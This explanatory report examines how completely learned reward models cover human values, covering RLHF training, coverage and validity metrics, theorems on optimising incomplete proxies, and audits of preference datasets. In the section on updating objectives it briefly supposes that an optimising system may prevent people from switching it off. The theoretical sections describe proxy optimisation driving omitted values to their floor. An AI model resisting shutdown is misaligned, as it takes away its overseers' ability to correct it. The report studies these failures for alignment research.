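# Measuring How Completely a Learned Value Model Covers What Humans Care About

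## What a value model is and what it would mean to cover human values

A value model is a learned model that scores outcomes, or responses to a request, by how much people would value them. AI developers rely on such models because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a tactful reply or a fair summary of a quarrel, is hard to write down as a rule, but most people can say which of two replies they like better. The most common value model for language models, the reward model, is a neural network that learns from such comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use to shape how a chatbot behaves.

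If something people care about doesn't affect the value model's score, this stage of training won't push the chatbot towards it, and strong optimisation may actively harm it. So it matters whether a value model leaves out something people care about, and how anyone could tell. Both depend on where the score comes from and what counts as leaving something out.

### How a reward model learns from choices

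*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Second, they collect preference data, which record the response a person chose from two or more responses to a prompt, and train a reward model on them. Third, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error guided by a numerical reward, so that the reward model scores its responses higher. RLHF is now one part of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

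Suppose someone asks for help with a resignation letter, gets a blunt draft and a warm one, and picks the warm one. The record contains the prompt, both drafts and the choice, but not the reason for it. The warm draft may also have been longer or better laid out. The reward model has to learn from many thousands of such records which differences tend to go with being chosen.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives response A the score s(A) and response B the score s(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

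P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. For each recorded choice, training computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the model gave that response 88%, and 2.13 if it gave it 12%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty, usually in a single pass through the data, because further passes tend to make the network memorise it.

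That one number has to reflect many things. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the culture of the people who did the choosing and the interface they used.

In the standard set-up, the chatbot then learns to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal version. The reward model thus serves as a proxy objective, a stand-in for what people want.

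The preference data, the value model and the chatbot are separate objects, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. Because the penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point, its responses may still reflect a value it learned in earlier training, even if the reward model leaves that value out. The chatbot can also lack a value that the reward model covers. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the chatbot is likely to produce.

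### How a value goes missing

A value dimension is a respect in which people judge things better or worse, such as fairness, loyalty or privacy. People disagree about what counts as a value, but this working definition is enough to locate a gap in a model's coverage. A dimension can be missing from the data, lost during learning, or lost when the model weighs dimensions against each other to reach a final judgment.

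A value model may miss a value because the responses in its training data never differed on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the language model that supplies the candidate replies almost never writes the religious kind, people have almost no chance to choose it, and better training won't recover the preference from their recorded choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a difference that varies between the responses people saw, so their choices can reveal something about it. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts which response they chose.

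The grief example is invented, but Zhang and colleagues found a real shortage of this kind. They drew sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models and checked them against the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, two axes from the World Values Survey that run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response on the traditional side, and 30% contained one on the survival side. When the researchers instead asked a single model for four responses representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods then learned these preferences substantially better than they had from ordinary samples, which indicates that the earlier problem was in the data.

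Variation is necessary but not enough to learn what people value, because they often skim. Someone who cares about privacy may pick a response that mishandles it because they missed the offending sentence in the fourth paragraph. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate what people value from what they noticed or chose by default, even with more data of the same kind.

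A second possibility is that the data varied the dimension and people's choices depended on it, but the model still failed to learn it. There may have been too few examples, or the preference may have a shape that the model cannot express. The latter is a real worry for any model that scores a response the same way for everyone. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 users with preset tastes. On 37% of the response pairs, one user preferred what another rejected. A single scoring rule fitted to all users predicted 52% of the choices held back for testing, barely better than chance, while rules fitted to each user predicted 91%. A value that some people prize and others dislike can cancel out in the pooled score, even when it shows clearly in each person's choices.

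How often this happens with real people is less clear. On two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the same researchers found no reliable gain from adding a personal term for each user. Their method could recover a preference they had injected into PRISM, but they don't rule out that it missed individual preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

Finally, a model may have learned a dimension and give it almost no weight. A typical reward model first converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, its internal summary of the text. As Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, sets out, the score is then a weighted sum of that list:

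score = w · h + b

where w is a fixed list of weights and b a constant. The summary may register perfectly well that a response gives away someone's address. If the weights on that part of the summary come to nearly zero, a response that gives the address away and an otherwise identical one that doesn't will score about the same.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. On new pictures that broke this pattern, its accuracy in the worst-affected group fell to 38.4%. Against plain grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, so it had learned what the birds looked like but relied mostly on the scenery. Refitting only the final layer, on a small set of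 pictures in which the scenery didn't predict the type of bird, got the network to use what it had learned about the birds.

Reward models have the same kind of final layer, so the same thing could well happen in them, but reading the weights is a poor way to find out. For each internal component of two widely used reward models, Nadaf compared how much it appeared to add to the score with how much the score changed when he swapped its activity between a preferred and a rejected response. The rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, so a component's apparent contribution was a poor predictor of its effect.

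A reward model whose scores don't reflect privacy looks the same from outside whichever of these three faults it has, but the repairs differ. A gap in the data requires new responses and new choices. A failure of learning requires more examples or a different kind of model. A neglected feature may need only a new final layer.

### Coverage and validity

To say how complete a model is, one needs a list to check it against. Such a list of values, viewpoints or concerns is a reference set. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on AI systems that represent human disagreement, define two ratios over it. Write R for the reference set and M for the set of things the system represents:

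Coverage = (number of items in both M and R) / (number of items in R)

Validity = (number of items in both M and R) / (number of items in M)

Wu and Bodhwani consider the viewpoints a chatbot mentions when asked about a contested issue. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model if M is the set of features that affect its score.

Suppose a reference list contains ten values and a reward model's score responds to twelve features. Six of those features are on the list, and the other six are things like length and bold type. Coverage, the share of listed values the model responds to, is 6/10, or 60%. Validity, the share of the model's features that are on the list, is 6/12, or 50%. Either figure is easy to push to 100% alone. A model that responded to every conceivable feature of a text would cover the whole list, but its validity would be very low because thousands of those features would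 be irrelevant. If it responded only to honesty, it would have perfect validity but 10% coverage. Irrelevant features also matter in practice. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, after controlling for length.

Both ratios also depend on how the two sets were built. Someone has to decide whether "discretion about other people's affairs" matches "privacy", and has to merge paraphrases so that one value isn't counted five times. For a reward model, someone also has to set a threshold for how much a feature must move the score to count, since almost any feature will move it a little. Wu and Bodhwani stress that who proposed the viewpoints, and who judged them defensible, shapes what coverage measures. A coverage figure therefore means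 almost nothing without a named reference set.

### Why test accuracy does not show the gap

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the person chose. A value missing from the model lowers its accuracy only slightly.

Suppose privacy decides 3% of the comparisons in a test. A reward model blind to privacy guesses on those and gets half of them right. On the other 97% it is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is

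0.97 × 80% + 0.03 × 50% = 79.1%

A model that handled privacy as well as everything else would score 80%. In a test of 1,000 comparisons, omitting privacy entirely reduces the number of correct predictions by nine, while chance variation in which comparisons are included typically shifts it by about thirteen. The test would need about 8,000 comparisons for the shortfall to reach twice the chance variation, and even then the developer would need to know that 80% was attainable, which nobody does. A model that had learned the reverse of people's privacy preferences, and got only 20% of those comparisons right, would still score 78.2%.

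A difference of nine-tenths of a point would be hard to notice in practice, because real accuracies vary far more than that for other reasons. In *DualEval* (2026), two reward models picked the same winner as humans in 57% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model and the subject, on test sets of 120 to 376 pairs.

Scoring the 30 privacy comparisons separately makes the fault obvious, because the model gets about 15 right instead of the expected 24. But someone must already have thought of privacy to run this check. Even this check fails when the gap began in the training data. Test comparisons usually come from the same source as the training comparisons, so a dimension that never varied in training will seldom vary in the test, and missing it won't lower the model's score.

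High scores on public benchmarks offer little reassurance either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models that had scored between 83.2 and 95.0 on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, and found that the higher-scoring models were not always less socially biased. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy often correlates poorly even with how well the chatbot performs after training, which is what developers want accuracy to predict.

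### What coverage leaves open

A model can cover a value but give it the wrong weight. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, responses that refused the user's request had a win rate 31 points lower, often when the competing answer was toxic. In HH-RLHF, an earlier dataset from the AI company Anthropic, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse than refusals. Refusal affects preferences in both datasets, so a count of covered values would include it for both, even though the two datasets would train a reward model to treat it in opposite ways.

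It is harder to determine the right weight than to determine whether there is any weight, partly because people's own accounts of what matters to them don't settle the question. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they later rated 29,347 responses. Their stated priorities predicted little about which concrete features their ratings rewarded.

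Agreement with the majority is also different from coverage. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a question on which a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a system that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. By the usual measure of distance between distributions, the error is only a tenth of the total, but the prediction omits the view of one person in ten. They also describe two equal-sized groups, one favouring an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A system that swaps its predictions for the two groups matches the overall 50–50 split exactly but is wrong about both groups.

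Coverage depends heavily on whether the reference set lists dimensions or viewpoints. A reward model that always prefers a secular condolence to a religious one responds to the difference between them, so it covers that dimension. If the set lists viewpoints, the model fails to cover the religious one.

Researchers have looked for gaps in value models by proving theorems about what is lost when a model omits a value, auditing preference data, and probing trained reward models. Others compare models with questionnaires from moral psychology and cross-cultural research, or deliberately remove a value and test whether a method detects the omission. Some survey people about whether an answer represents their view, or gather open-ended responses to find concerns that nobody had thought to list.

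## Theoretical results on the cost of leaving a value out

A value model that covers nine of the ten things people care about may produce much less than nine-tenths of a good result, depending on what happens to the tenth while a capable system increases the other nine. Theorists have worked this out for several simplified settings, and in some of them a single omission ruins the outcome.

### The claim that value is fragile

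In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by anything less than a detailed and reliable copy of human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thought that leaving out any one of several values could be enough to cause this, though not that every omission would. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives novelty as an example. A system with all our values except novelty might have people replay a single perfect experience forever. The entry compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

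The phone number comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it. A partly correct phone number is useless, but the dispute is about whether a partly correct set of values is too. Resolving this requires a model of how a system affects the values it ignores.

### A proxy that omits some attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective leaves out some of what a person cares about. The world has L attributes, each something the person cares about, and the person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the system a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until it can't improve the proxy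 any further.

An attribute can be almost anything that comes in degrees. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that it might be one person's well-being, in which case omitting the attribute leaves that person out.

Under Theorem 1, if a system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose the proxy omits privacy, and privacy is still above its floor. Lowering it slightly frees resources that the system can spend on an attribute the proxy includes, such as speed. This raises the proxy score, so the system hadn't yet reached the best state available and wouldn't have settled there.

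Leaving an attribute out of a proxy need not reduce utility. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes x and y can total at most 5, and utility is x + 2y. If neither can go below zero, optimizing a proxy that includes only y pushes x to zero and y to 5. This is also the best possible state, because a unit of y is always worth more than the unit of x given up for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommender system, which picks the posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents the user's limited attention.

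When every attribute starts at 5, the squares total 100 and utility is 20, the highest this limit allows. If the system then maximises ad revenue plus engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, diversity and well-being drop to zero, while the other two rise to √50, or about 7.07 each. Utility falls to about 14.1, so the designers lose 29% of it by using a proxy that omits half the attributes. Utility would have fallen to 10 with only one attribute in the proxy and to 17.3 with three.

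Utility can only fall from its maximum, so consider a feed that starts below it, with ad revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. Utility is 16. If the system shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, and then falls to 14.1. The proxy score rises throughout, so the proxy would look like a good guide to utility if judged only by its early results. Neth notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) observed similar curves when they optimised against a simplified reward model.

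### How far utility can fall

A loss of 29% is a long way from losing almost everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the conditions for the stronger result. Take any utility level u, however low, and consider the states that are both affordable and at least that good:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The condition is that this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Loosely, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach states that are infeasible or have utility below u. By Theorem 2, this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at u or below, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

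Utility can keep falling only if lowering the omitted attribute keeps freeing resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an instance of the theorem, but it can't show an unlimited fall. Attention use depends on the square of well-being, and the square of −3 is 9, so pushing well-being below zero uses up attention just as raising it would, and the system gains nothing by doing so.

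Another of Neth's examples has that property. Happiness is x, beauty is y, utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only happiness drives beauty to its floor. If the floor is 0, happiness and utility both end at 4.25. If the floor is −10, happiness gains another 0.07 and utility ends at −5.7. If the floor is −100, utility ends at −95.7. Lowering the floor from −10 to −100 makes the system give up 90 more units of beauty for an imperceptible gain in happiness, because beauty doesn't count in its objective.

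Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2. First, real floors may be high enough that optimizing an incomplete proxy still leaves us better off. For example, with beauty's floor at 0 and both attributes starting at 2, the same proxy raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though incomplete proxies can obviously do harm when there is such a limit.

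Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today's. Given Theorem 1, fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than when they started. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. The department may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but if significance falls to nothing, no number of papers makes up for it.

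Actual Balance assumes much of its conclusion, but it is still useful because it provides a question to ask about each value missing from a model. Would people prefer things as they are now to a situation where the missing value is as low as possible and everything in the model is as good as possible? The answer is probably yes for a chatbot's honesty and no for its sense of humour, but a coverage percentage counts the two omissions equally.

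These results all describe where optimisation ends up, not how fast it gets there. So they can't be used to predict how much a chatbot loses in an ordinary training run, which penalises it for drifting far from its starting point.

### Proxies that cover every attribute

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit some attributes. A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply, as when someone who doesn't know the right weights adds them all up. This probably describes reward models better, since almost any feature of a text changes their scores a little. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to such a proxy, because lowering any attribute lowers the proxy's value.

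A small weight may not help much, though. Suppose the recommender maximises a weighted sum of its four attributes under the same limit as before, and the designers still value all four equally.

| Weights in the proxy | Attributes covered | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 15.5 |
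| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 4 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 of 4 | 10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10.3 |

Halving the weight on two attributes lowers the designers' utility by one unit. Cutting the weight to a tenth is nearly as bad as leaving the attributes out. The proxy in the last row does worse than the one that covers half the attributes, although it covers all of them.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) worked out how bad the outcome can be when optimizing a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. The answer depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, optimizing some such proxy will bring human value down to a given level or lower if and only if some point on the frontier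 is that bad. This is because, for any point on the frontier, one can construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and scores highest at that point.

In the recommender example, the worst points on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, so utility can fall to 10 even under a proxy with full coverage. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. The number of meals served and customer satisfaction both matter, and the system has accurate data on each. Some proxies that reward both still lead the system to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

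So covering every attribute isn't enough for safety, but it does keep a system from lowering one attribute for no gain elsewhere, because that would lower the system's own score. The recommender will never end with all four attributes at zero. A proxy with full coverage can reach the worst state of all only if the set of possible states has an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues call possible "but not terribly natural". Partial disasters like the restaurant's can happen without such a shape.

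A proxy that is right about almost every state can still be catastrophic, meaning that fully optimising it leads to the worst state. For their finite world, Cross and colleagues set attributes aside and compare human value with the proxy's score state by state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers accept the proxy if the two disagree on no more than a fraction β of the states. If people rate some states above others but regard none as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test whenever β permits at least one error, which means β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

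Their illustration is a railway junction with two trains and two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but a system that maximises it still crashes the trains. With twenty switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy that was wrong about only one of them would pass a test that allowed one error in a million, and maximising it could still cause a crash.

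The test can be somewhat looser if people regard several states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then undervalue all of them too. With 10 perfect states out of 100, it must be wrong about at least 11 states. In a continuous world, however, no tolerance is strict enough, because a proxy can always have a narrow enough spike at the worst state and still pass.

This is an extreme form of the weakness of test accuracy. Accuracy averages over all the cases in a test, but an optimiser looks for the highest-scoring state, which may be one that the model badly overrates.

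Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist but do not show that they are likely. They concede that the spiked proxy is not "particularly natural", and they expect that most natural proxies able to pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce, which their model does not cover.

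*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a less contrived failure. It proves that when people choose with later consequences in mind, a common method of reward learning can mistake a step towards a goal for a goal in itself. In the paper's example, a woman picks vegetables over ice cream for the sake of her health, and an assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys vegetables.

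Even a slight mistake of this kind can be disastrous. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 100, but the system can reach it only about once in a hundred steps, for an average of roughly 1 per step. The stage just before the goal has a true reward of −1 per step. If the proxy assigns that stage 5 per step instead, the system scores best by staying there forever, while the person receives −1 at every step. A coverage check would not detect this error, because the proxy still gives the goal its full 100. It is an error of validity, since the model rewards something that people never valued for its own sake. The paper proves this only for a world with three states, but conjectures that the problem is much more widespread.

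The same three researchers have also tried to show that bad proxies are typical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which virtually any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between what an agent acting at random would achieve, which is useless but fairly harmless, and what a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve. To stay above the threshold, the objective would have to carry a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want. A reward model can't carry more of that information than the recorded choices it learned from.

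This result goes well beyond an existence proof, but it depends on its conditions. It is meant for worlds where optimising an arbitrary goal would leave things far worse than they are today. It also doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do.

### Updating the objective or optimising less

Nobody has a complete list of human values, so designers can't simply add the ones that are missing. Observing people won't produce such a list, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal an irrational agent's preferences. The remedies in these papers therefore assume that the objective will stay incomplete.

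Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing it as the world changes. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

At each point the person picks a proxy that includes the J most sensitive attributes. If the system doesn't waste resources, any small step that raises this proxy also raises true utility. The person then checks the new state and picks again.

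In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). In the feed that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, ad revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for the other two, so the proxy should mention those two. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the person should stop the system. The proxy brought utility down to 14.1 when left running, but it delivers the full 20 if someone halts it in time. If the system may waste resources, only switching it off at once is guaranteed to be safe, and that gains nothing.

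A second proposal is to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed while the system improves the rest. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy's score is then a real gain, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible state. They admit that this would be hard to do, since a system can't easily hold steady many things that nobody has listed.

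Neth finds the updating scheme too demanding as well, because it requires someone to measure the sensitivity of every attribute, including the omitted ones. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He considers a more modest rule, which is to optimise the best proxy available until things start getting worse, then revise it and try again. This requires only a sense of whether life is getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to judge, because the harm may arrive late or have some other cause. The system may also prevent anyone from switching it off.

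Cross and colleagues favour systems that don't maximise at all, such as the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the available actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If the proxy overrates a single disastrous setting of the junction with twenty switches, a maximiser chooses that setting every time. A quantiliser that draws evenly from the top 1% has about 10,500 settings to choose from, so it picks the disastrous one about once in that many tries.

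Picking at random from the highest-scoring states protects well against a rare, isolated error, but probably much less well against a missing value. If the recommender's proxy omits diversity and well-being, nearly all of its highest-scoring states have little of either, so a random pick from among them will too.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The right amount is hard to find. In the recommender example, the best stopping point is where all four attributes reach 5, but a designer who tracks only ad revenue and engagement quality would see both keep rising smoothly past that point.

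## Audits of the preference data a value model learns from

The theorems assume that we know which attributes a proxy omits. Nobody knows this about a real reward model, but auditors may be able to inspect its preference data, and the model has probably not learned a value that never made a difference in that data. Some auditors label the data using a list of values they wrote beforehand. Others use software to find how paired responses differ, then check which differences predict people's choices.

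### Counting values from a list

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) took the list of values in *Value Imprint* from philosophy. They searched nine journals, including *Ethics* and *Utilitas*, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. They kept the 120 they could read in full and judged relevant to AI, noted the main value discussed in each, and grouped these values under seven headings.

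Five researchers then assigned one heading to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. On 200 items that all five labelled independently, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Heading | Share of items | A user's message under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | Where can I get a flu vaccination? |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | Which branch of the military is largest? |
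| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | I want to rob my dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | An insult comparing Latinos to rats |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | Help me feel less anxious around people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | How can I lose ten pounds quickly? |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | How do I buy a slave? |

The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. The classifier was right about 80% of the time in testing and 84% of the time in a human check of 500 results. Justice and rights was the least common label in every dataset, making up 1.76% of HH-RLHF, 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04% of WebGPT Comparisons. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data contain too little about justice and rights to capture the full range of people's preferences on them.

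The design can't support that conclusion, because the labels mostly record what a conversation is about. A question about buying a slave concerns rights whether the reply condemns slavery or recommends a dealer. In one HH-RLHF item, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the reply people chose suggests changing the definition of a woman. The researchers counted it under civility and tolerance, though they noted that the content was unethical. A large share of a dataset's items could therefore be about justice even if the preferred replies were unjust.

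The hand-labelled shares also pool the responses people chose with those they rejected. The classifier scored the two sets separately, with almost identical results. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of each set, and wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen responses and 33.71% of the rejected ones. However, the two transcripts in an HH-RLHF pair are normally the same up to the final reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so in longer conversations it probably processed the same text twice. The similar shares therefore don't show that people's choices had nothing to do with values.

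Giving each item only one label hides values that are usually secondary. For example, if someone asks a medical question and the better reply is the more discreet one, the item may well be labeled as information seeking rather than privacy. The taxonomy also lists privacy under duty, while the description of the results puts it under justice. The table doesn't show what share of the data concerns privacy.

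Even 1.76% of HH-RLHF's 169,352 pairs is about 3,000 pairs, which may be enough to learn from if the two responses in each pair differ in the right way. The classifier's 1.76% is also uncertain, since the researchers' own labels give 3.12% for the same dataset, nearly twice as much.

Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values is mainly Western and that another list would give different results. Their list has no entry for loyalty or tradition, for example, so the audit couldn't have shown that either was missing from the data.

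### Comparing the stances of chosen and rejected responses

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also started from a list, but they compared chosen responses with rejected ones. Their list had 11 contested topics, such as abortion and immigration, and they used a language model to judge whether each response supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. They examined HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by an AI model. In most pairs, the two responses took much the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

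If so, training on these datasets should leave a chatbot's stances roughly where they were. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with three training methods and describe the changes as minimal. That description fits their results on abortion, where no stance shifted by more than 13 percentage points after training on UltraFeedback. It fits their results on climate change less well, since support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO, the usual way of training a chatbot against a reward model, and by 27 points under SimPO. These larger shifts may occur because small differences in stance add up over many pairs, or because responses in a preferred style also tend to take a particular stance.

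The researchers then built a dataset with an obvious contrast, pairing a response that supported a position with one that opposed it for each of 9,453 prompts. PPO still hardly changed one chatbot's support for immigration, which moved by 0 points when the data favoured support and by −2 points when the data favoured opposition. DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, had a much larger effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. So a chatbot's failure to change is poor evidence that its reward model learned nothing.

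### Letting the differences emerge from the data

Movva and colleagues designed the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* to audit preference data without starting from a list, because an auditor who starts from one can only find what is on it. Only the last of the method's four steps uses people's choices.

First, an embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one list from the other represents how the two responses differ. For the blunt and warm resignation letters, this would include the difference in tone and any difference in length, layout or content.

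Second, a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from a small set of features. It has 32 features for a whole dataset and uses about four, on average, for each pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the feature, negative when response B has more, and zero when the pair doesn't differ on it.

Third, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the two responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgments correlate with the feature's values.

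The remaining features are the dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the differences between responses for which people's choices could reveal a preference. This stage uses only the responses, so a developer can check whether they vary in the right ways before paying anyone to compare them.

The fourth step finds the expressed preferences by fitting a formula to the choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

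Here z is the value of one feature for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant α accounts for a general tendency to pick A. If β is clearly different from zero, the feature predicts choices after controlling for length, so it counts as an expressed preference. The correlation may not be causal, but a reward model can learn it either way.

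If a measurable difference between responses doesn't predict which one people choose, people could have favoured one side but, on average, didn't. People can disagree even when the average preference is clear. In Community Alignment, responses written in paragraphs had a win rate 48 points lower than those with lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

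### Results from seven datasets

Movva and colleagues list all the features for seven datasets in the October 2025 version of their paper. The datasets are the four already mentioned, advice and answers from Reddit, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the training mixture Tulu 3.

| Dataset | Differences found | Of which predict choices | Largest effect on win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
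| LMArena | 22 | 7 | −31 for refusing a request |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | −48 for paragraphs instead of lists |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | −14 for going along with a violent or illegal request (tied with three others) |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | +44 for an informative answer rather than a refusal or brief reply |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | +31 for concise, direct advice |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | −34 for fulfilling a harmful request |
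| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | +43 for coherent, fluent language |

Weak effects are easier to detect in larger datasets, and Community Alignment is the largest, so the numbers in the third column aren't a fair ranking. The kinds of difference are more informative. Most concern directness, format, detail, tone or refusal, and none of the 160 descriptions mentions privacy or loyalty.

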